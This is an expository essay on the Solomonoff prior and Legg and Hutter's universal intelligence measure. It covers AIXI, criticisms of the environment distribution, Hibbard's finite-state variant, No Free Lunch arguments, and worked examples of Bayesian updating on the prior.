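# The Solomonoff prior and its posterior: choosing a prior for predicting and measuring agents in our universe

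## What are the Solomonoff prior and the intelligence measure built on it?

The Solomonoff prior is a probability distribution over everything a computer program could output. It gives every such sequence of data a positive probability, with higher probabilities for sequences that short programs can generate. Ray Solomonoff introduced it in 1964 as a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Like any prior in statistics, it assigns each hypothesis a probability before any data come in. Updating on data then produces a posterior, in which hypotheses that fit badly have lost probability or been ruled out.

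*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) later used the Solomonoff prior to define intelligence. It scores an agent by the reward it can expect in every computable environment, giving simple environments more weight than complex ones. Some of these environments consist of a single symbol repeated forever, some have physics unlike ours, and most contradict something that people have already observed.

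On 18 September 2012, Alex Altair suggested four changes to the measure in *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Three concern reward: replacing the reward signal with a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), dropping the requirement that total reward stay bounded, and finding a way to score an agent whose utility function nobody knows. The fourth, which Altair thought the least important, concerns the environments. To judge how powerful an agent will be in this universe, Altair wrote, "you probably want to replace the Solomonoff prior with the posterior", meaning the prior updated on data from our universe. Testing on all possible programs might be fine for an agent that plays arbitrary computer games.

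One commenter replied to all four points, answering this one in a single line: "That's what the agent is supposed to do by itself." Another reader mentioned Jürgen Schmidhuber's problem solver OOPS, which stores its solutions to earlier problems for use on later ones. A third brought up Ben Goertzel's "pragmatic general intelligence", which rates an agent relative to a given prior over goals and environments and so leaves the choice of prior open. The thread ended after six comments without resolving the disagreement.

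Altair was thinking of the person doing the measuring, who already knows a good deal about the world, while the commenter was thinking of the agent, which learns as it goes. Whether it matters which of them does the updating depends on how the prior and the measure work, so we need to define both.

### Programs and their lengths

A universal machine is a computer that can run any program, given enough time and memory. Fix one such machine, U, and write its programs as strings of 0s and 1s. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop:

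K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A long irregular string has no such short program, and most strings are irregular. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n−10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

The definition requires that no valid program be the beginning of a longer valid program. This keeps the total weight of all programs at or below 1. Without this requirement, every bit string could be a valid program. There are 2^n strings of length n, each with weight 2^−n, so the weights would sum to 1 at every length, and the total over all lengths would be infinite.

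K depends on the choice of U, since a task that is easy to write in one programming language can be awkward in another. The dependence has a limit, though. Any other universal machine U′ can run a translator, a program q that makes U′ imitate U. Put q in front of a program for U, and U′ prints the same output. So complexity on U′ exceeds complexity on U by at most the length of q. A translator in the other direction gives the matching bound, and therefore

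|K_U(x) − K_U′(x)| ≤ c for every x,

where c depends on the two machines and not at all on x. This is the invariance theorem. For prediction it is reassuring: as Leike and Hutter point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), a change of machine changes the number of prediction errors only by a constant. Still, a constant number of bits is a constant *factor* in probability, and the factor can be huge. A translator of 100 bits allows a hypothesis to gain or lose a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

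### The prior

K measures one finished object. For prediction one needs the probability of a stream of data that is still coming in, and Solomonoff's construction gets it by feeding the machine coin flips. Each input bit is 0 or 1 with probability one half, so a particular program of length l turns up with probability 2^−l. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x:

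M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), over all programs p whose output begins with x

(Each program counts once, at the point where U has read just enough of it to print x. Its longer continuations add nothing further.)

Suppose that only three programs print a given x, one of 5 bits and two of 8 bits. Then M(x) = 1/32 + 1/256 + 1/256 = 10/256, or about 0.04. The prior's forecast weights each program by its term in this sum, so if the 5-bit program prints a 0 next and the other two print a 1, the forecast is 0 with probability 8/10 and 1 with probability 2/10.

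The Solomonoff prior M gives far more probability to strings that short programs can print than a uniform prior does. If each bit is a fair coin flip, a string of a million zeros has probability 2^−1,000,000. Under M, its probability is at least 2^−100 if a 100-bit program prints it.

M can represent chance even though it sums over deterministic programs, because the input is random and a program can use it. For example, the first c bits of a program can instruct the machine to copy all further input to the output. To print x this way, the machine must read those c bits and then x itself, which happens with probability 2^−c · 2^−length(x). The second factor is the probability that a fair coin gives x, so M includes the fair coin as a hypothesis with weight 2^−c. Other programs turn their random input into biased coins, noisy signals or anything else that a computer can simulate.

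Collecting programs by the process that they simulate leads to the other standard way to write the prior, as a mixture:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x), with weights w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

Here ν runs over the computable processes, and ν(x) is the probability under ν that the data begin with x. The sum also has to include processes that may stall and print nothing more, whose probabilities add up to less than 1. M and ξ agree to within a constant factor for every x and are interchangeable for most purposes. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes this approach as combining several old ideas. A Bayesian who does not know the true distribution uses a weighted mixture of candidates. Epicurus taught that one should keep every hypothesis consistent with the evidence, so the mixture includes everything a Turing machine can handle. Ockham preferred simple hypotheses, so they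 get larger weights.

### Agents, environments and rewards

Besides predicting, an agent takes actions that affect what it sees next. Legg and Hutter model this with two functions. A policy π takes the history so far and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. An environment μ takes the history, including that action, and returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. They alternate, and the framework doesn't specify how either works internally, so a policy could be a learning algorithm or a human pressing buttons. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, but the environment determines what earns it, so choosing an environment also means choosing a task.

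Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a guessing game. Each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will land heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is 1 or 0 dollars. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so a policy that always guesses 1 earns an average of 50 cents a round, while one that always guesses 2 earns 25 cents.

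If the coins are biased so that each lands heads with probability above two thirds, the best guess changes from 1 to 2. At a probability of 0.9, two heads come up 81% of the time and one head only 18%. A policy that keeps a tally can detect the bias and adapt. The fair game and the biased game are different environments, and the player can learn which one it is in only from experience.

Comparing policies over a long run requires adding up rewards that arrive at different times. The usual method is to discount each later reward by a fixed factor. Legg and Hutter rejected it because any fixed factor also fixes how far ahead the agent looks (about 20 rounds at 0.95 per round), and for any such horizon some task needs a longer one. They wanted a single definition with no parameter to set, so they admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, and defined the value V(π, μ)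 as the total reward that policy π can expect in environment μ. Altair wanted to remove the bound on total reward, and the commenter objected that without it one may end up comparing infinities.

The guessing game fits the rule if round k pays 2^−k dollars instead of one dollar. Always guessing 1 then has a value of 0.5 with the fair coins and 0.18 with the biased ones. Always guessing 2 has a value of 0.25 with the fair coins and 0.81 with the biased ones.

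### Universal intelligence

The score itself is a weighted sum of these values. Legg and Hutter call it universal intelligence and write it with the Greek letter upsilon:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), over all computable environments μ with total reward at most 1

K(μ) is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes the environment μ. Because an environment is a rule for producing probabilities, not a string of bits, K(μ) is defined as the complexity of μ's number in a numbered list of the computable environments.

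Suppose, for illustration, that the fair guessing game has complexity 20 and the biased game has complexity 30, since the bias takes more bits to specify. The biased game then gets 1/1,024 of the fair game's weight. Over these two environments, in units of 2^−20, always guessing 1 scores about 0.5002 and always guessing 2 scores about 0.2508. But if the evaluator has watched these coins for an hour and seen heads nine times in ten, almost all the weight should move to the biased game, which reverses the ranking of the two policies. This reweighting is a small-scale example of Altair's proposal.

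Legg and Hutter had to choose some set of weights, because infinitely many environments can't all be weighted equally. They justify their choice by Occam's razor, which they argue for from the agent's point of view. Many hypotheses fit the data an agent has seen, so it needs some other reason to prefer some of them. Intelligence tests already reward the simpler hypothesis. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10, and a test marks that answer correct, even though the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also yields 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its next value is 58.

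Occam's razor can fail in a particular case. In Legg and Hutter's example, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" The player wins the note by answering Yes and loses it by answering No. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has learned to say Yes, but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might survive by luck. Legg and Hutter conclude that a measure of intelligence should reward good use of the razor on average, over many environments, and weighting each environment μ by 2^−K(μ) does this. Each extra bit of description halves the weight because each bit has two possible values.

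The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. An intricate environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does is complex but very easy. Legg and Hutter deliberately used complexity because a hypothesis has to model the whole environment, not only the part that produces reward.

Legg and Hutter also had to decide which environments to include. The set of all probability rules is too large, because most of its members have no finite description, so no computer could run a test on them, and they offer little structure for an agent to learn. Legg and Hutter therefore included only computable rules. These rules can still involve chance, because the probabilities of a coin flip are computable even when the sequence of flips is not. They may also include the rules of our own universe, since Legg and Hutter knew of no evidence that a Turing machine could not simulate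 the physical universe in this sense.

The argument from Occam's razor is about an agent that has few observations. An evaluator choosing an agent for a job on Earth has many, and the argument gives no reason to keep weight on worlds that those observations rule out. But Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that didn't depend on any particular species, culture, set of senses or kind of environment, so they based it on computation. Using data from our universe would bring back some of that dependence.

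Under the intelligence measure, a general agent can outrank a specialized one. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, scores very low. Its value in the chess environment is high, but that environment is complex and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in any other environment. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action led to reward after which observation scores higher, because many environments have some regularity that a table can capture. In one simple environment, an agent earns reward only when it does the opposite of what it did last time. The table learner misses this pattern because it doesn't remember its past actions. An agent that remembers its last two moves finds the pattern, and so scores higher than the table learner.

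Legg and Hutter were unsure how high humans would score. People should do well in extremely simple environments. But much of the brain is set up to process signals from human sense organs, so they allowed that a person's universal intelligence might not be so high compared with that of some machine-learning algorithms. This uncertainty is odd for a measure of intelligence, but it follows directly from the choice of weights, because skills useful in our world raise the score only in proportion to the weight of the worlds where they work.

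The intelligence measure also depends on the choice of universal machine. By the invariance theorem, switching machines changes each environment's weight by at most a constant factor, but the factor can differ between environments, so the switch can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter conceded this but expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents as long as the machines were simple. They knew of no elegant way to single out one machine as the right one.

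### AIXI

Υ(π) can also be read, up to a constant factor, as the expected reward of an agent that follows π in an environment drawn at random, with probabilities proportional to 2^−K(μ), without being told which environment it is in. The policy with the highest possible Υ is therefore the one that maximizes expected reward under this uncertainty.

Hutter had already defined that policy in 2000 and named it AIXI. On each turn, AIXI weights every environment μ by 2^−K(μ) times the probability that μ would have produced the observations and rewards so far, given the actions taken. It then uses those weights to calculate the total future reward expected from each available action, assuming that all later choices are also the best ones, and takes the action with the highest total. Υ is highest for AIXI by design, since Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that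 Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations.

In the first of those steps, the agent updates its prior to a posterior. This update is the reason for the commenter's one-line reply. An agent of this kind starts with the whole list of possible worlds and narrows it itself, so an evaluator who narrows the list beforehand seems to be doing the agent's work. Hutter also proved that AIXI approaches optimal performance in every environment where a general agent can do so.

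### What nobody can compute

No program computes K, M or Υ exactly. To be certain that a program is the shortest one that prints x, one has to rule out all the shorter ones, some of which keep running without printing anything. Turing showed that no general method can tell whether such a program will ever stop. M is a little more tractable, because one can run all programs in parallel and add 2^−length each time one of them prints x, so that the total approaches M(x) from below. But in general one can't tell how far the total still is from M(x). Υ depends on K, so it has the same problem, and it also requires a sum over infinitely many environments.

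AIXI is even harder to compute. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that it is not even limit computable, which means that no algorithm can produce a series of guesses at AIXI's actions that is sure to settle eventually on the right ones. They also showed that a slightly relaxed version, which comes within a small margin ε of the best expected reward, is limit computable. LessWrong's encyclopedia-style entry *AIXI* compares the agent to the perfect rolling sphere of elementary physics, which is unrealistic but hard to do without when trying to understand more complicated cases.

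Legg and Hutter likewise treated their measure, Υ, as a definition and a practical test as a separate project. They compared this to randomness, where no finite set of checks can certify a sequence as random. If randomness were *defined* as passing a certain set of checks, someone could build a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. They thought it better to have a clean definition and imperfect tests for it. They suggested testing an agent by generating programs at random, running the agent in the environments those programs describe, and weighting the results by program length. The agent would then be tested in whatever worlds short programs happen to produce.

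## How well does the prior over all programs fit a world like ours?

Short programs mostly produce worlds unlike ours, and testing agents in them could distort the agents' scores. *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) criticizes the prior for putting most of its weight on very simple tasks and almost none on environments that contain other agents.

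Simple tasks are a problem because success at them doesn't track intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that a very simple program does better than the smartest human on many of them. For example, a one-line program can press a button whenever a light comes on, ten thousand times in a row, without the mistakes a person would make. If tasks like this dominate the score, the program can outrank the person. Legg and Hutter had allowed for something similar when they declined to predict a high score for humans, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues treat it as a fault in the measure.

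The complaint about other agents applies to complex environments too. Even a very complex environment, if it comes from a random program, will look nothing like what a human, an animal or a robot meets in its life. An evaluator could add three-dimensional space and simple physics, but that might only yield a world like Mars, with rocks and gravity and no other agents. Some random programs generate life, and a few generate intelligent life, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues put the probability of these at almost 0 for many universal machines. They cite a study in which chimpanzees and human children did about equally well on problems of space, quantity and causality, while the children did better on social problems, a difference that a test without other agents would mostly miss.

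"Almost 0" is a judgement, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give no calculation for it. The true figure is hard to guess, because K depends on a program's length and not on its running time. A program that states some simple physical laws and then runs for the equivalent of billions of years could be short and still produce oceans, animals and people, with no extra bits to specify the animals. It would need extra bits to turn that universe into an environment in Legg and Hutter's sense, since it must pick out what one creature senses and attach rewards to it. The total also depends on the universal machine. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues concede that some machine would make populated worlds common, though they think that finding it would amount to writing down the desired distribution directly.

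If populated worlds do have tiny weight, that is a bigger problem for an intelligence score than for a forecast, because the weights in Υ are fixed. A forecaster's weights change as data come in, so a world that starts with little weight can gain more.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed the Darwin-Wallace distribution, which fills environments with agents that have done well in earlier rounds. They did not want to copy the human world by hand, because they were aiming for a measure that isn't built around humans, and a copy would be useless for agents far beyond human intelligence.

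### Twenty people against a learning algorithm

The same five researchers also ran a pilot experiment, reported in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011). They gave the same test to 20 people and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of how good each action seems in each situation and updates it after every reward.

Each environment was a small board of cells connected by one-way moves. Two computer-controlled pieces, Good and Evil, repeated the same fixed sequence of moves. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones. The player could see the whole board but had to work out which piece was which. Rewards ran from −1 to 1, and a player moving at random could expect 0. The human version used coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a skull and crossbones on Evil would have given people an unfair hint.

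Each test had seven boards, with 3 to 9 cells. Players had 20 moves on the smallest board and 80 on the largest, or 350 across all seven, which was expected to take a person about 20 minutes. The human players were PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department. Each took a different randomly generated test, and Q-learning was run on the same 20 tests.

The people earned an average reward of 0.237 and Q-learning earned 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = .506). The number of cells had no significant effect on reward, but reward fell significantly as the pattern became more complex, with a correlation of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the move sequence with a standard program and measuring the size of the result.

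Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test had missed a real difference in intelligence between Q-learning and people. They blamed the distribution of environments, which favours very simple patterns and leaves no room for rich interaction even when the complexity is high. They thought a better distribution would give more weight to environments where knowledge builds up over time and where other agents respond to what the player does.

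The experiment only weakly supports that diagnosis. Before the test, the researchers tried 400 parameter settings for Q-learning, each for 1,000 sessions on random environments, and kept the best. The people got a page of instructions, though they could carry what they learned from one board to the next, while Q-learning started afresh each time. With only 20 people, a non-significant difference doesn't show that people and Q-learning performed equally well. The environments were also much narrower than Legg and Hutter's. Good and Evil never reacted to the player, and the generator was not Turing-complete, so it could not produce every computable pattern. The test used one board of each of seven sizes and weighted them equally, so it only loosely reflected the 2^−K weights it was meant to examine.

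A longer test might not have favoured the people. Some of them found the hardest patterns very difficult, and Q-learning improves with more moves.

A follow-up, *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012), bears more directly on the complaint about missing agents. It tested Q-learning and two related algorithms on nine-cell boards. When each played alone for 10,000 moves, all three came close to the score of a little above 0.5 achieved by a simple program that steps towards Good whenever Good is in a neighbouring cell. When the three learners competed for rewards on the same board as the simple program, a random mover and an "oracle" that knew where Good would go next, their scores fell to the level of the random mover's.

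Even without the oracle and the follower, the learners averaged less than 0.02 after 10,000 moves, so strong opponents were not the cause of their low scores. These algorithms need a separate table entry for every arrangement of the board, and each extra player multiplies the number of arrangements, even one that moves at random. When the random mover was also removed and the learners had 100,000 moves to learn in, two of the three got close to 0.2.

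So for these algorithms, a score from an empty world is weak evidence of how well they do in a populated one. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues didn't test any people, but they guessed that people would still manage on the crowded boards, which would produce the gap between people and algorithms that didn't appear in the first test.

### Do environments above 100 bits count?

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) gives a numerical version of the complaint about simple tasks, objecting that an agent's score under Legg and Hutter's measure depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

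There are infinitely many environments but only finitely many programs of up to 100 bits, so all but finitely many environments have a complexity above 100 bits. An environment with a complexity of 101 bits has a weight of 2^−101, or about 4 × 10^−31, so leaving out one of them makes a negligible difference. But there are a great many such environments, and the effect of leaving them all out depends on their combined weight.

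A standard theorem gives the count. Up to a constant factor,

number of objects with complexity below n ≈ 2^(n − K(n))

K(n) is the complexity of the number n, which is small. For n around 1,000, it is roughly the 10 bits needed to write the number, plus a few more to mark where it ends. The theorem subtracts K(n) because no valid program can be the beginning of a longer valid one, so a program has to encode its own length, which takes about K(n) of its bits.

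The count roughly doubles with each extra bit, so most of the objects below n lie within a few bits of n, where each has a weight of about 2^−n. Multiplying the two gives their combined weight:

2^(n − K(n)) · 2^(−n) = 2^(−K(n))

The weight of a single object falls exponentially with its complexity, but the combined weight of all objects with complexity near n falls only about as fast as 1/n, with a small correction. The same holds for environments. For any string x, there is an environment that rewards the agent for pressing two buttons in the order given by x, and its complexity differs from K(x) by at most a constant.

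The exact weight above a given complexity threshold is uncomputable, but it can be compared with the series 1/(n (log₂ n)²), which adds up to about 1 starting from n = 2. A second theorem guarantees that 2^−K(n) is at least some fixed fraction of the series' nth term for every n. About 10% of the series' total lies beyond n = 100, 3.4% beyond a million, and 1.7% beyond a trillion. The true tail eventually shrinks more slowly than any formula a computer could evaluate, including this one. This is because some enormous numbers, such as 2^(2^100), have very short descriptions, and objects with complexity of about n have a combined weight of 2^−K(n) however large n is.

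These results hold only up to constant factors, so the share above 100 bits could be large or small on a particular machine. But they undercut the inference from "each one is negligible" to "all of them together are negligible". *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) makes a weaker point that is true on every machine. For any margin ε, a finite number of environments determines all but ε of an agent's score, because the weights have a finite sum. This gives no reason to expect the cut-off at 100 bits, and no algorithm can calculate the cut-off for every ε.

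Even so, Alexander may be close to right about which environments determine the agents' *ranking*, though for a different reason. Most objects with a complexity of 10,000 bits consist of a short rule plus nearly 10,000 bits of arbitrary detail. A typical environment at that level is therefore more like the two-button game with an order chosen by coin flips than like a rainforest. On a first pass through that order, no agent can do better than chance, and every agent earns the same when averaged over all possible orders. Environments like this can have a lot of weight and still add almost the same amount to every agent's score.

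An exception occurs when the order repeats. An agent with a good memory then does better than others on the second pass, provided that some of the environment's reward is still available. Legg and Hutter allow the timing of rewards to vary between environments, so in some of them rewards will come late enough. Hibbard noted that if all environments had the same fixed timetable of rewards, even the best agents would receive almost no reward as the environments grew more complex, because the agents would need ever longer to learn.

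This changes the objection that the prior fits our world poorly. Complex environments may well have significant weight as a group, but most of their complexity is random detail rather than the kind of structure that makes a forest or a city hard to deal with.

### Hibbard's minimum size

Hibbard doubted that shorter programs deserve more weight in an intelligence test. Shorter programs are better in prediction, where each program is a candidate answer, but in an intelligence test each program is a question. Longer programs pose harder questions, so arguably they should count for more. The conference version of his paper includes this argument, with a note that the reviewers had discouraged it. Hibbard acknowledged a mathematical obstacle, which is that if infinitely many environments share a finite total weight, the weights must eventually fall towards zero.

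Hibbard got around this problem by making the number of environments finite. Each environment is a finite state machine, a table that gives the next state, an observation and a reward for every combination of state and action. Hibbard thought this was realistic because the physicist Seth Lloyd had estimated that our universe holds no more than 10^90 bits of information, which would make it a finite state machine with up to 2^(10^90) states. An evaluator admits only machines with at least L states and at most H. Because of the upper limit, the weights no longer have to shrink with size and can even grow, while the lower limit keeps a few tiny environments from dominating the score.

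Hibbard had a specific reason to worry about domination. He proved that for any environment one likes, there is a universal machine that gives it half of all the weight. The construction is simple:

- The one-bit program 1 runs the favoured environment.
- A program that starts with between 1 and n zeros followed by a 1 never halts, so it describes nothing.
- A program that starts with n + 1 zeros runs whatever follows them on an ordinary universal machine.

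With n = 20, all other environments together have less than a millionth of the weight. An agent's score is then half its value in the favoured environment, plus at most a millionth. If that environment is chess, Deep Blue ranks near the top. Hibbard concluded that the measure needs some constraint on the choice of universal machine. In his finite version, a minimum size for environments serves the same purpose.

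He gave no value for L, and it's hard to see how to choose one. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call a minimum complexity "clearly an arbitrary choice". If the minimum is 1,000 states, there's no obvious reason it shouldn't be 900 or a million, and the choice might change which of two agents ranks higher. They also mention scoring an agent by the highest complexity at which it still does significantly better than random play. That removes the minimum, but the environments would still come from the same distribution.

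A floor also doesn't address the lack of animals and people, because it removes only the trivial worlds at the bottom and leaves the rest of the class unchanged. If all tables of the same size then get equal weight, as in Hibbard's finite version, the result can be worse than the original problem.

### Why the No Free Lunch theorems don't apply

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best known of the No Free Lunch theorems, which states that all optimization algorithms perform equally well on average when every possible problem has equal weight. If the theorem applied to measures that average over all environments, such as Υ, every agent would have the same measured intelligence.

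Hibbard proved a version of the theorem for his finite model. His version assumes that an environment never returns to an earlier state, and that all environments with the same number of states have the same weight. He thought the first assumption holds in our universe because of the second law of thermodynamics. To see why the theorem holds, take any environment in which the agent reaches some state s and takes an action a there. The class also contains an environment whose table is identical except that it gives a different reward for action a in state s. Until it receives that reward, the agent sees the same things in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. Pairing all the environments this way shows that every possible reward is equally common at every step, whatever the agent does, so every agent scores 0.5 if the possible rewards are 0 and 1.

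The proof works only if the two environments in each pair have equal weight, and under the weights 2^−K they usually don't. Suppose one environment gives a reward of 1 for pressing the left button in every round, and another does the same except in round 7,341, when it gives 0. A program for the second environment has to specify the exception, which takes about 13 more bits, so the second environment has roughly 1/8,000 of the first one's weight. An agent that has received a reward from the left button 7,340 times is then right, on average, to press it again. With equal weights, its experience would not help it predict the next round.

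Hibbard also concluded that a useful measure has to weight environments so that their past helps an agent predict their future, and weighting by program length does this. The theorem therefore gives no reason to reject the Solomonoff prior, but it doesn't single it out either, because many other unequal weightings also avoid its conclusion. A weighting could, for example, favour worlds with animals in them, or worlds consistent with everything observed on Earth so far. Hibbard wanted to describe environments in an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, and to use numbers for actions and observations. This would give more weight to environments like the physical world, which people mostly describe with numbers.

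### Evidence that real data are simple

We need some evidence about the world to choose among the unequal weightings. Compression software routinely shrinks photographs, text and recorded music by thousands of bits or more. It would be nearly useless if real data were like coin flips.

In *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World* (2010), Hector Zenil and Jean-Paul Delahaye ran large numbers of simple computing devices, such as small Turing machines and cellular automata, and counted how often each short binary string appeared in the output. They then counted the same strings in images, files from a hard drive and DNA sequences. The two sets of frequencies were correlated, as one would expect if the real data also came from something like random programs. But the test covers only short strings, where the most common patterns are things like runs of a single symbol, which many processes produce.

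Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis offered an explanation for such a bias in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, published in 2018. They studied systems that turn an input into an output, and asked how likely each output x is when the input is random. For a broad class of systems they derived an upper bound:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(x) − b)

K̃(x) is an estimate of the complexity of x, and the constants a and b depend on the system. This pattern has been found in RNA folding, in systems of differential equations and in a model of financial trading. None of these is a universal machine, yet the probability of an output falls off with complexity much as it does under the Solomonoff prior. The bound is only an upper limit, so complex outputs must be rare, but simple outputs can be rare too.

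In 2023 Micah Goldblum and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They argued that real problems produce simple data far more often than a uniform distribution would, and that neural networks also favor simple data. They were responding to the argument, often based on the No Free Lunch theorems, that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner. They showed that networks designed for images can compress data from unrelated fields, and that language models give higher probability to simple sequences even before training, when their weights are random.

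Together these results are good evidence for some preference for simplicity, but much weaker evidence for the exact weights 2^−K. Practical compressors and small machines detect only regularities that are quick to find, while K reflects every regularity that any program could exploit. The results also don't answer the complaint about other agents. A recording of a busy street is far simpler than noise of the same length, but far more complex than Good and Evil going round a nine-cell board. A prior can correctly give the street more weight than the noise and still give it too little weight compared with the board.

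All of this evidence also comes from our own universe. Someone who trusts the Solomonoff prior because photographs compress well has already used observations to help choose a prior, and could use many more.

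## What does observation do to the programs in the prior?

Bayes' rule turns observations into new weights. Write the record, whatever it consists of, as a string of bits D. A process ν starts with weight w(ν) and gives the record probability ν(D). Its weight after the update, in the form used in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), is

w(ν | D) = w(ν) · ν(D) / ξ(D)

The denominator ξ(D) is the mixture's probability for the record. It equals the sum of w(ν) · ν(D) over all processes, so the new weights add up to 1. The mixture's forecast for the next bit is a weighted average of the processes' forecasts, using the new weights.

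A deterministic program gives any record a probability of either 1 or 0, so one wrong bit permanently reduces its weight to zero. A probabilistic process loses weight gradually. For example, a fair coin gives each new bit probability one half, so each bit halves its weight relative to a deterministic program that got the bit right, but its weight never reaches zero.

### Five hypotheses and eight bits

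Suppose that the prior contains these five hypotheses, and ignore everything else in it:

- A prints zeros forever.
- B alternates, printing 010101 and so on.
- C prints the Thue-Morse sequence, which starts with 0 and grows by repeatedly adding its own mirror image in 0s and 1s: 0, then 01, then 0110, then 01101001.
- D* prints 01010101 and then ones forever. (The star distinguishes it from the record D.)
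- E is a fair coin.

The record is 01010101.

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Probability of the record | Product | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, all zeros | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, alternating | 1/8 | 1 | 512/4096 | 512/529 |
| C, Thue-Morse | 1/32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D*, switches to ones | 1/256 | 1 | 16/4096 | 16/529 |
| E, fair coin | 1/16 | 1/256 | 1/4096 | 1/529 |

The second bit refutes A, which had more than half of the total weight. The third bit refutes C, and the other six refute nothing. Each of the eight bits also halves the coin's weight relative to B and D*. B predicts that the ninth bit will be 0, D* predicts 1, and the coin gives each a probability of ½, so the probability of a 1 is 16/529 + ½ · 1/529, or about 0.031.

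Nearly all of that 3% comes from D*. Its share of the total has risen from 0.8% to 3.0% only because other hypotheses lost weight; B predicted everything that D* did. B had 32 times the weight of D* before the update and still does, because the rule multiplied both weights by the same number. When two programs both reproduce the record, their relative weight still depends entirely on the prior.

If the ninth bit is 0, it rules out D* and leaves B with 1024/1025 of the weight. If it is 1, it rules out B and leaves D* with 32/33. The coin has the rest in both cases.

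Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, updates one bit at a time, multiplying each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave the latest bit. Eight of these updates give the same weights as a single update on all eight bits, because a forecaster's probability for the whole record is the product of its probabilities for the successive bits. A predictor that starts from the prior and reads the record will therefore make the same forecasts from then on as one that is given the posterior. For pure prediction, it doesn't matter who does the updating that Altair proposed, as long as somebody does it.

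It also doesn't matter whether the evidence came before the theory. Astronomers knew about the drift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general relativity explained it, and philosophers of science have asked how such old evidence can support a new theory. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, answers that a universal prior contains every computable theory from the start, including those nobody has thought of yet. The weight of general relativity depends on its complexity and how well it fits the evidence, not on when someone writes it down. A theory that fits only because its author copied the evidence into it must include that evidence in its description, so it starts with a low weight.

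### Counting the survivors

In the other form of the prior, M, no program loses weight gradually, because each program is deterministic and either reproduces the record or contradicts it. The fair coin is the program that copies its random input to the output. Of the 256 possible eight-bit inputs, exactly one makes it print the record. Each new bit rules out half of the remaining inputs, which appears in the mixture as a gradual loss of weight.

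In Hutter's description, if we run all 2^l strings of length l as programs, the fraction whose output begins with x approaches M(x) as l grows. Updating M on the record D therefore means deleting every program that contradicts D and rescaling the rest. M(D) is the fraction of the prior that remains after the deletion.

For a long record that fraction is tiny. If D contains a million bits of pure noise, roughly one part in 2^1,000,000 is left. This does not by itself imply that the remaining programs are a narrow set that agree about the future.

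### Every future survives

For any future behaviour, some program prints the record D and then behaves that way. One such program starts with a short instruction, followed by the shortest program for D. The instruction makes the machine print that program's output and then treat the rest of the input as a new program. The instruction and the program for D together take K(D) + c bits, where c is the length of the instruction. After reading them and printing D, the machine is in the same position as a fresh machine reading coin flips.

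This gives a lower bound on the probability of the record followed by any continuation y:

M(Dy) ≥ 2^(−K(D)−c) · M(y)

The bound is a special case of a general fact stated in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026). If the first k bits of the input are fixed and coin flips supply the rest, M assigns any output at least 2^−k times the probability that the machine prints it.

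So y can be a future in which every instrument on Earth reads zero from tomorrow, or one in which the data continue with the digits of π. If a program can generate our data followed by y, then y has positive weight both before and after the update, because the update removes only programs whose output doesn't match the data so far. Some of the remaining programs may simulate beings who deliberately reproduce our data.

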